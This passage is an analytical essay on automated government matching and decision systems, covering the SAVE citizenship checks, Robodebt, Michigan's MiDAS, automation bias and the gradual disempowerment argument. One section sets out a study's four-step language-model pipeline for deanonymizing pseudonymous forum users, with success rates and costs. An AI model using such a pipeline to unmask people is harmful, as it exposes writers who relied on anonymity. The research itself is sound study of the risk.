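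The frequency of such errors is less certain. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, which Techdirt republished, found that DHS had to correct results it had sent to at least five states. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. In April 2026, the newspaper also reported that DHS credited SAVE with identifying 24,000 potential noncitizens on voter rolls. If Travis County were typical, about 6,000 of them would be citizens. The true number could be higher, because some citizens had never had to show proof, or lower, because Travis County's records may be unusual.

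These figures are small compared with the more than 59 million voter queries since the relaunch, an official count cited by PolitiFact. The 24,000 flags amount to about one voter in 2,500, and 6,000 mistakes would be about one in 10,000. At that rate, a clerk who looked up ten people a week would see a mistake about once in 20 years. A state that checked 18 million people at once would get about 1,800 mistakes in one search, and some of the people affected would not open the letter.

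The errors also have to be weighed against how many noncitizens register or vote. Georgia officials found about 139 votes by noncitizens among 32 million cast since 1992, according to PolitiFact. DHS believes the problem is far larger. Its *Alien Voter Registration Summary* claims that more than 250,000 noncitizens are registered in California, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Nevada, but DHS has not said how many of them voted. A lawsuit described by the UCLA Voting Rights Project accuses federal officials of withholding their method and evidence for similar claims.

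### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and its allies sued over the new system in September 2025. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sooknanan ruled for them, holding that the changes broke both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, which restricts disclosure of Social Security numbers. The judge set aside the new system and did not need to decide the plaintiffs' claims under the 1988 matching law.

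The government's reply is close to the incremental argument. Sauer's (2026) *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, filed with the Supreme Court, describes the changes as updates that help DHS carry out an old duty, since a 1996 law already required it to answer states' questions about citizenship. Sauer argues that SAVE never declares that someone is not a citizen, that it only reports whether the government can confirm that someone is, and that the state decides what to do next. Sauer also says that sharing Social Security data inside the government does not injure anyone in a way that courts recognise.

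This argument has some merit. Florida, Texas and three other states had sued before the update because the old SAVE could not usefully answer most of their questions, so the duty to answer them meant little in practice. Sauer says the new version handled more than a million requests a day, for benefits as well as voting.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 4 September to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, largely because the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act too late. Judge Katsas dissented, reasoning that SAVE was returning information about people the states had already identified, not handing Social Security numbers to the states (Smith, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*). This is premise 1 again, and it fairly describes any single row in the spreadsheet, but it leaves out what a state learns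 by submitting every row.

On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal, with three justices dissenting (docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). States can use the new system for now, but no court has made a final ruling on whether it is lawful. Votebeat judged the order unlikely to affect the November elections, because federal law limits what the president could do so close to a vote (*Why the Supreme Court’s latest pro-Trump ruling*, 2026).

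### Why old posts can identify their authors

Project Match and SAVE both need structured records with a shared key, usually a Social Security number. Most writing about people has no such key. Someone who comments on a forum under a pseudonym may mention their city one year and their job the next. Until recently, only a patient investigator would have put those remarks together.

A few ordinary facts are enough to identify most people. A study by Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows why. In a postcode with 10,000 residents aged up to 80, there are about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, nearly six for every resident. If the residents were spread at random over these combinations, about 84% would share theirs with nobody.

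Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this with ordinary prose. Their method has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads a user's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify the writer, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar.
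3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the best candidates with the unknown writer and picks one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match and reports only those above a chosen threshold.

The researchers needed people whose identities they already knew so that they could check the matches. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had the system look for the right account among about 89,000. In two other tests, they split one person's posts on Reddit, a large discussion site, into two profiles and tried to match them.

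In the results, precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people it correctly identifies. The older method in the table is adapted from a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews.

| Task | Candidates | Recall of the older method at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
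| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later posts | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

In the first task, 45.1% recall meant correctly identifying about 445 of the 987 people, with four or five wrong guesses. An attacker who accepts more mistakes can find more people, and the best recall at 90% precision was 68%. The reasoning step mattered most in the first task. Without it, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%, because the right account was usually near the top of the list but often not first.

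The film task was hard because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of those users and 48.1% of the users who had mentioned ten or more. Each detail people add makes them easier to identify, even if the detail is trivial.

The researchers also gave models access to web search and asked them to name people directly. Of 338 Hacker News users, the agents named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. They were less successful with interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details, where they appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers could not fully confirm those matches.

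The models do a skilled investigator's work more cheaply, and Lermen and colleagues don't think they notice anything the investigator would miss. Premises 1 and 2 are both true here, since nobody collected a new post and a person could have done the matching by hand. But the resulting link between an account and a person may never have been in any file. Somebody who wrote about an illness under an invented name in 2015 was relying on the cost of an investigation to stay anonymous, and cannot now go back and write more carefully.

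### How far the results extend

People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are probably less careful than people with something to hide, and removing the link afterwards doesn't make their posts any more careful. Recall is therefore likely to be lower for cautious users, as the researchers accept. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, but recall rose when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory doesn't fully explain the results.

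In the main tests every person also had a match somewhere in the pool, which is often untrue in practice. Let π be the share of people who have a match. Lermen and colleagues give this formula:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

TPR is recall. FMR is the share of people with a match whom the system identifies as someone else, and FPIR is the share of people without a match whom it identifies as anyone. Suppose recall is 45% and both error rates are 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If only one person in 100 does, precision drops to 47%, so more than half of the system's identifications are wrong.

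An attacker can respond by setting a stricter threshold. In the test that compared earlier and later Reddit posts, the researchers estimate that the system could still find about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one in 10,000 had one. They also project about 35% recall at that precision among a million candidates, but this figure is rough because they extrapolated it from tests on at most 10,000. The models they used are now a generation old, and newer ones would probably do better.

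### Is the analysis really at fault?

A defender of premise 1 can answer that these harms started before the analysis, which only exposed what was already wrong. SAVE would not have flagged Nel if his record had been right, and no model could have named a writer who had posted less. On this view, the remedy is to correct bad data and collect less data.

The point about bad data is largely right for SAVE. If the Social Security Administration learned of every new citizen immediately, most of the known errors would disappear, and many people would see little to object to. But a citizenship code that was correct in 1998 was good enough for paying a pension. It became misleading when DHS used it to check a voter in 2025, because the new use required more current data.

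Better data cannot help the forum writer either, because the harm comes from accurate matching. A system that always named the wrong person would leave the writer safe, although it would be bad for other people. One can test the objection in other cases by asking whether anyone would still have a complaint if every record were correct. In the Social Security case, people would still object to the government's power to assemble a file on each citizen, which was the fear behind the data centre debate in the 1960s.

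Nobody can search records that were never kept, which is a good reason to avoid gathering things like bulk telephone records without a clear need. But a pension office has to know when people were born, and an online forum has to store its posts. People accepted those collections for what the holders could do with them at the time. Legislators who write a rule that applies only at collection have to anticipate every later use, and those who passed the Social Security Act in 1935 could not have foreseen a nationwide search of voter rolls.

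### What people gain from matching

Matching also does a lot of good. The HEW pilot found 116 improper payments among 216 hits, a far higher rate than officials could expect from opening files at random. States can use SAVE to learn that a voter has died. The Journal reports that several secretaries of state, who run elections in most states, call the new version a valuable tool. An office that can compare records may also ask applicants for fewer documents.

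The same method can find people who are entitled to help. American school districts check their pupils against the list of families who receive food assistance, and enrol the matching children for free school meals without making their parents apply. Many of these parents would never have filled in the form. On the four questions this is a change in kind, as Project Match was, because officials check every pupil and no longer need an application, but few people would want it undone.

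The consequences of a mistake are different, though. A child the match misses can still apply on paper, and a child it wrongly includes gets a lunch. When a match threatens something a person already has, such as a vote or a benefit, that person may have to prove the computer wrong. Some people have had to disprove automated welfare debts after receiving a demand for money. The school also needs to know only that a child qualifies, which the food assistance office can confirm without sending the family's file.

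## Public offices: from officials who decide to systems that decide

Premise 3 of the incremental argument is that an official still decides. Hong Kong's police rely on it to defend face searches, and the US government relied on it to defend SAVE. The premise is reassuring only if the official has enough time and information to disagree with the computer's result. In some public offices officials have lost both, and in others no official looks at the case.

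### Officials who make policy at the counter

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term street-level bureaucrats for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion over what those people get. A statute may require an applicant to be available for work, but an official has to decide whether a man with a bad back and a sick child qualifies. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that such decisions, and the routines staff invent to cope with their workload, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He did not think this discretion was unlimited, and Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that dense rules and clients' demands constrain these officials.

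If Lipsky is right, a government that takes officials out of a process changes its policy even if parliament doesn't change the law. The change may be an improvement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials used to award student grants. The officials knew many of the students, telephoned some to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

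### How discretion moved to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, distinguish three stages in the automation of such offices.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store information | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
| Human part in each case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Staff the office depends on | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
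| Discretion of staff who apply the law | Ample | Little | None |

The student grants office went through all three. It installed computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. This required standard categories, which left officials less to judge. By the early 1980s they could do little but accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Premise 3 was still formally true, since the official was legally responsible for every grant. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the information themselves, so the office needed fewer clerks as well.

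Dutch traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, police officers could let speeding drivers off with a warning, and prosecutors could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. Since then, cameras have photographed speeding cars and a central computer has sent fixed fines. Bovens and Zouridis write that the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

At the third stage, discretion passes to the people who turn the statute into software. They decide what a vague term means and which records to link. For example, the designers of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. A designer's odd reading of a rule affects every applicant in the country, rather than only the people who come to one official's desk. But the designer's reading is written down in one place, and a court can correct it for everybody at once.

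Bovens and Zouridis call this transformation insidious. Ministers approved the new rules and the spending on computers, but nobody explicitly debated whether the whole change was desirable. The change happened in small steps of the kind premise 5 supports.

The account applies best to large offices that decide thousands of cases under if-then rules. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it would also fit teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis and colleagues later extended it to inspectorates and regulators.

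### What Australian officials did before Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The department had already been matching welfare and tax records since 1991. According to the acting ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the department found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year between what recipients had declared and what employers had reported to the tax office, but had staff to investigate only the 20,000 that looked most serious, or about 7%.

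An officer would check the file and ask the recipient for payslips. If that did not settle the matter, the officer could require the employer to send payroll records. Officers needed these details because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax records gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The guidelines allowed officers to divide the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

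Robodebt turned income averaging from a last resort into the normal method. In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, identified five changes. The department treated the employer's figure as the main evidence of income, even if nobody had confirmed it. Recipients had to disprove that figure, and if they did not, the system averaged their income automatically. The department also tried to keep staff out of the process, and it went back about five years, where it had previously reviewed one year at a time.

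### How averaging invents a debt

To illustrate the problem, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works for the first half of the tax year and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully declares no earnings for them.

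| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Her real income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | No claim | $50 |

Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would lose ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 of each payment. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of $5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to $6,435. She owes nothing. Her declaration and her employer's report were both accurate, and the only error was the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

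An expert witness to the royal commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the averaging assumption was especially unlikely to hold for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Averaging exaggerated some debts, but Glenn found that it sometimes worked in the recipient's favour.

One of those people was Deanna Amato. The department sent eight letters about a $2,754 debt to her old address, then took her tax refund of $1,709.87, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. After she went to court, officials recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her. Glenn describes another woman whose debt fell from $4,386.09 to $507.55 after an officer reassessed it by hand. By then she had lost her job, which she attributed partly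 to the stress and the hours she had spent on the phone to the department.

### What changed when the officers' checks went

From July 2015, before the scheme was automated, the department's staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. The flaw was therefore in the rule, which an official could apply just as wrongly as a computer. But in that phase everyone who replied spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. Glenn thinks the project's managers failed to see how much this mattered.

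In September 2016 the department fully launched the automated version and began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of people it used to investigate in a year. If an officer had spent just one hour on each notice, the department would have needed about 530 full-time officers. The staff budget had limited how many people the department could accuse, and automation removed that limit.

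The department also made it hard for people to reach the staff who remained. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact after the first letter, so managers could have expected most people not to answer. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

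Automation only partly explains why Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, though the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* attributes the reversal to it. Ministers and managers could have bought the same software and kept the rule that an officer must obtain payroll records before claiming a debt. But they expected the scheme to save money mainly by needing very few staff, and it would have needed more if officers still had to prove each debt.

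The royal commission described Robodebt's automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from predefined actions (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The scheme's central calculation was a division, so it did not require advanced AI. Robodebt is useful evidence because the harm cannot have come from a model that nobody understood.

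Officials could truthfully make most of the case that Robodebt was an incremental change. The data matching was the same as before, and an officer could have averaged the income by hand. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) notes that the calculation had not changed, although the information going into it had. On the four questions from earlier, however, the scheme changed in kind. It affected hundreds of thousands of people whose discrepancies the department would previously have left alone. It also no longer needed the cooperation of officers or employers, and was no longer limited by the cost of investigations.

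### Repayment and blame

The law had not changed to permit any of this. In September 2019 the government's chief legal adviser concluded that averaged tax data could not by itself prove a debt. That November, the government conceded in Amato's case that the process was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had announced the scheme as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

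The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard that the scheme had driven young people to despair, and the press had reported a young man's suicide within the scheme's first months. It also found that evidence of deliberate fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. Some recipients owed money, but the commission thought nobody knew how many of their debts would cover the cost of recovery.

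Among its 57 recommendations, the commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, the government should publish the rules its software applies, and an independent body should be able to audit the systems. It also recommended that the agency consult its front-line staff when it designs a programme.

### Michigan's MiDAS

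Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records and looked for signs of fraud. In some cases MiDAS spread workers' pay evenly over a quarter, which made them appear to have earned money in weeks when they had no work. It sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, and if they failed to answer in time, it could find them guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The usual penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest.

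The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| Who made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some involvement by an employee | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 34,000 wrong findings by MiDAS alone and 10,000 with an employee involved. "Wrong" means there was no fraud, though the agency had overpaid some of these people by mistake. The gap between the percentages suggests that employees prevented some errors, but it does not show how many, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. People who never saw the questionnaire probably made up a larger share of the MiDAS-only group.

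The 44% error rate is more troubling for premise 3, because an official had a part in those decisions. In 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone, and the state later refunded about $21 million. A 2017 law requires more than an employee's involvement. Before the agency can find someone guilty of fraud based on a discrepancy that a computer identified, it must examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted intentionally.

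### Whether a reviewer can catch the mistakes

People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned them about problems. When the computer failed to warn them of a problem, those students missed it 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed only 3%. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

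Students in a simulator may not behave like experienced caseworkers, and more recent evidence is less one-sided. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officials trust advice more because it comes from a computer. It does not show that they check advice carefully, since they may defer too much to algorithms and human experts alike.

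In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which calls to a child abuse hotline to investigate, and software shows them a risk score for each call. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had said. In Robodebt, an officer who saw only an annual total would have had nothing to compare it with.

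Partial automation can be worse than either more or less automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson of Dutch officials who used software to apply the law. The legal quality of decisions improved greatly when the software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it for the rest as well. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level office, in which a person works under the computer's direction, may be the worst of their three types. This counts against offering premise 3 as a safeguard, because the premise describes such an office.

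Reviewers also need time. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. They told researchers that they lacked time and worried about how their managers would react, though the software may also have been right in nearly all the other cases.

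ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a private American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours. Cigna disputed the report. If it is accurate, a doctor signed each rejection, so premise 3 would be true, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

A public office that wants to rely on human review could test how well it works. Auditors could record how long officials spend on each case and how often they overrule the system, and could occasionally insert a case with a known mistake to see whether anyone notices. If officials catch 30% of the planted errors, a system that is wrong in 5% of cases will still leave errors in 3.5% after review.

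### Language models in casework

Bovens and Zouridis thought that offices could automate firm rules much more easily than laws that require an official to weigh competing interests. Language models weaken that distinction because they can read a letter or an interview and write a plausible argument about it.

Britain's Home Office tested two such tools on asylum cases and published an evaluation in 2025. One summarised interviews with applicants and saved officers an average of 23 minutes a case. The other searched for information about applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Officers can't tell whether a summary is accurate without checking it against the whole interview, which takes up much of the time the tool saves.

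Britain's welfare department uses AI to read incoming letters and move those from vulnerable people to the front of the queue. This can get help to someone in days instead of weeks. Officials still decide each claim, but they may take longer to see letters from people whose distress the software overlooks.

Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a system that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts. State officials expected it to cut the time for some rulings from several hours to about five minutes, with a human referee approving the result. A referee who attended the hearing can recognise a draft that misstates it, but if referees spend only five minutes on each ruling, they will have little chance to reconsider one that reads well and is slightly wrong.

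The US government's Medicare programme began a larger trial in January 2026. In six states, companies use AI to help decide in advance whether the programme will pay for certain treatments. A qualified clinician has to approve any refusal, which is again premise 3. But the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, so they have a reason to want refusals and quick approval of them by clinicians. The trial also penalises inappropriate refusals, and how well the penalties work will depend largely on how many patients and doctors challenge refusals.

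These systems are much more capable than Robodebt's averaging, and that could help people. A model given a recipient's whole file might have detected that she had reported losing her job in January. But managers could also use such a model to write 20,000 persuasive letters a week demanding money from people who owe nothing.

### What officials get wrong without computers

The case for automation is strongest where officials are inconsistent. In the 2007 study "Refugee Roulette", Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared decisions by American immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. The cases differed, but not nearly enough to explain that gap, so an applicant's future depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

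Automation can also reach people whom officials would miss. Since 2019, Estonia has used its population register to offer family benefits when a child is born, so parents no longer have to find out what they qualify for and apply. Like the American free school meals described earlier, this works well because the rule is simple, the records are up to date, and most mistakes do the family little harm.

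Much office automation changes very little. When the Dutch police and prosecutors first computerised their traffic records in the late 1970s, they still judged each case as they had before, so at that stage the change was only one of degree.

Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the software's result if it is plainly unjust to someone with unusual circumstances. They also suggest that offices publish their decision rules and guarantee a personal assessment to anyone who requests it. An office could then automate most decisions and keep officials for the cases that need them. However, this relies on people asking for an assessment. Robodebt's victims could request a reassessment too, but many did not know that the department had made a mistake, and others never received the letter.

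### The "Chancellor Trap"

Robodebt lasted four years although averaging was unlawful throughout. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, offers a general explanation for why the people in charge did not stop it sooner. A ruler who cannot read everything depends on intermediaries to select information and draft decisions. Power shifts to them, while the ruler keeps the formal right to decide. Niu argues that AI now fills this role and can contain failures within an administration, so that fewer become public.

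The name comes from Chinese history. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister to take all power for himself. He received far too many documents to handle alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each. The emperor could reject a draft, but then he had to work out an answer himself, so he usually approved it. A caseworker who receives a fluent draft from a language model is in much the same position.

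Niu tests part of the theory with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome measured is whether a public database recorded any AI failure in a country in a given year. When a country's online government services improved by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded failure fell by about 10 percentage points.

This is weak evidence. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a second estimate that is significant relies on only six countries. The database depends on press reports and includes failures of private products, which a government's online services would be unlikely to conceal. As Niu accepts, the data also cannot show whether a government is hiding failures or preventing them.

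Niu also cites Robodebt, arguing that the automated system insulated the cabinet from the scheme's effects and allowed it to continue long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual one. The timing suggests instead that automation made the failure so large that it was hard to miss. The version that staff ran by hand in 2015 applied the same flawed averaging rule to 100,000 discrepancies but caused no comparable outcry. The automated version caused a national scandal within about four months. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts, and the main federation of welfare charities had already written to the minister about averaging.

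The scheme was unlawful, and people kept that hidden. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how the department assessed income would not change. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and another intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including the minister who had approved work on the proposal.

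As in Niu's account, the cabinet received a misleading draft, but officials had written it. Ministers could then cite the ombudsman's 2017 report for two more years, because Glenn had accepted the department's assurances and concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available. Tribunal members ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept using the method for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish such rulings.

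Some of the evidence fits Niu's theory better. The department reported that complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. Glenn suspected the number was low because staff often settled a problem by reassessing the debt, without recording a complaint. The woman whose debt fell to $507.55 had written to the minister that she was having suicidal thoughts, and the department apparently did not count that as a complaint either. A manager who looked only at the complaint figures could have believed the scheme was working.

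Automation also removed people who might have warned those managers earlier. Under the old process, an officer who compared tax data with payslips would have seen week after week that the averages were wrong, and could have told a supervisor or refused to sign. The supervisor might have ignored the warning, as senior officials ignored others. But once the department stopped collecting payslips from employers, its staff no longer had the evidence that would have shown them how often the system was wrong.

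## What these cases imply for gradual disempowerment

A government that needs thousands of people to carry out a policy has to allow for some of them refusing. This is a practical limit on its power, much like the cost of watching camera footage, and software that does officials' work can remove that limit. Some researchers think that if this happened in enough offices, armies and companies, people would end up with little influence over their own societies. They call this gradual disempowerment.

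### The argument as it applies to states

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case for economies, culture and states. They call a state aligned with its people to the extent that it does what they want, and they don't claim that any state does so completely. For states, the argument has roughly six steps:

1. Most states serve their people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
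2. Two ties keep a state aligned. People steer it deliberately, for instance by voting, and it also depends on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI can do much of the work these people do, so the state comes to depend on them less.
4. Voting and other deliberate controls then weaken too, because a government loses less by ignoring voters.
5. Governments will adopt AI anyway, because it saves money, challenges authority less than officials do, and helps them keep up with rival states.
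6. Losing influence in one part of society speeds up the loss in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it.

Parliaments, courts and elections could therefore survive while people gradually, and perhaps irreversibly, lost influence over them. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

Most of the argument depends on step 2. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers who needed their subjects' taxes and military service had to become more responsive to them. They contrast this with the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, so it needs little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

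The evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil, and it has remained one.

Pensioners are another difficulty for step 4. Rich democracies need little work from them and no military service, but spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. One can reply that pensioners have allies in workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a whole population without useful work would have no such allies. Still, both examples suggest that votes can protect people long after the state stops needing their labour, so step 4 is less certain than step 3.

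### Two refusals that mattered

On 11 September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent, whom he wanted the service to investigate. Walters showed the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in a safe. In 1973 he gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the service had treated the people on it more harshly than other taxpayers. The attempt to misuse tax audits became part of the case for impeaching Nixon.

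Walters had no legal veto, and Nixon could have dismissed him. But Nixon needed the IRS to do the work, and a new commissioner might also have refused or talked to the press.

In the second case, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government on 9 October 1989, facing roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Many people expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Some militiamen had refused to turn out, and three local Communist Party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting local party leader, Helmut Hackenberg, phoned Berlin for instructions but got no clear answer in time, and the local commanders pulled their forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

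The security forces held back partly out of refusal and partly because they had no clear order to act. The crowd's size also mattered, since it outnumbered them almost nine to one. But the government's power that evening depended on people who lived in Leipzig and might have had relatives in the march. Kulveit and colleagues are referring to this kind of dependence when they write that a government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it draws its police and soldiers.

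### When staff comply

People in such positions often obey. Under pressure from the White House, Walters's own agency had set up a unit in 1969 whose staff spent four years gathering files on about 11,000 activists and organisations.

People have also willingly carried out far worse orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion ordered about 500 men to kill Jews in the Polish town of Józefów, and offered to excuse any who felt unable to do it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen accepted the offer at first. The battalion shot around 1,500 people that day.

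A refusal also achieves little if the government can easily find someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. Other officers carried out the order, and a court martial sent Xu to prison for five years. Bahrain has long recruited many of its police abroad, which makes them less likely to sympathise with a local crowd. In 2011 its government put down a large uprising with help from these police and from Saudi and Emirati forces.

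So the need for willing staff is an unreliable limit, and it is strongest when an order requires many people who are hard to replace. A simple formula illustrates the effect of numbers. If an order needs n people, and each independently has a chance p of refusing or leaking it, then:

chance of at least one refusal or leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking an order, an order that needs 100 people has a 63% chance that at least one of them will do so. If it needs only three people, the chance is 3%.

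Real people do not decide independently. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 65% of participants gave a stranger what they believed was the strongest electric shock because an experimenter told them to. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused, only 10% went that far. Obedience spreads the same way refusal does, so 100 frightened officials may be no better a safeguard than three. But a large staff at least gives one brave person the chance to influence the others.

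Automation reduces n. An office that replaces 97 of its 100 caseworkers keeps its name, its statute and its minister, and parliament rarely has to vote on buying the software. Officials can truthfully say, as in premise 4 of the incremental argument, that they have claimed no new legal power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, public offices are likely to shrink for some time before any runs without staff, and the chance of a refusal will fall long before it reaches zero.

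### Who gains the power that citizens lose

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer and safer than today, with better public services, but have little influence over the state. In the absolute form, they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Both differ from a concentration of power, in which some people lose influence and others gain it.

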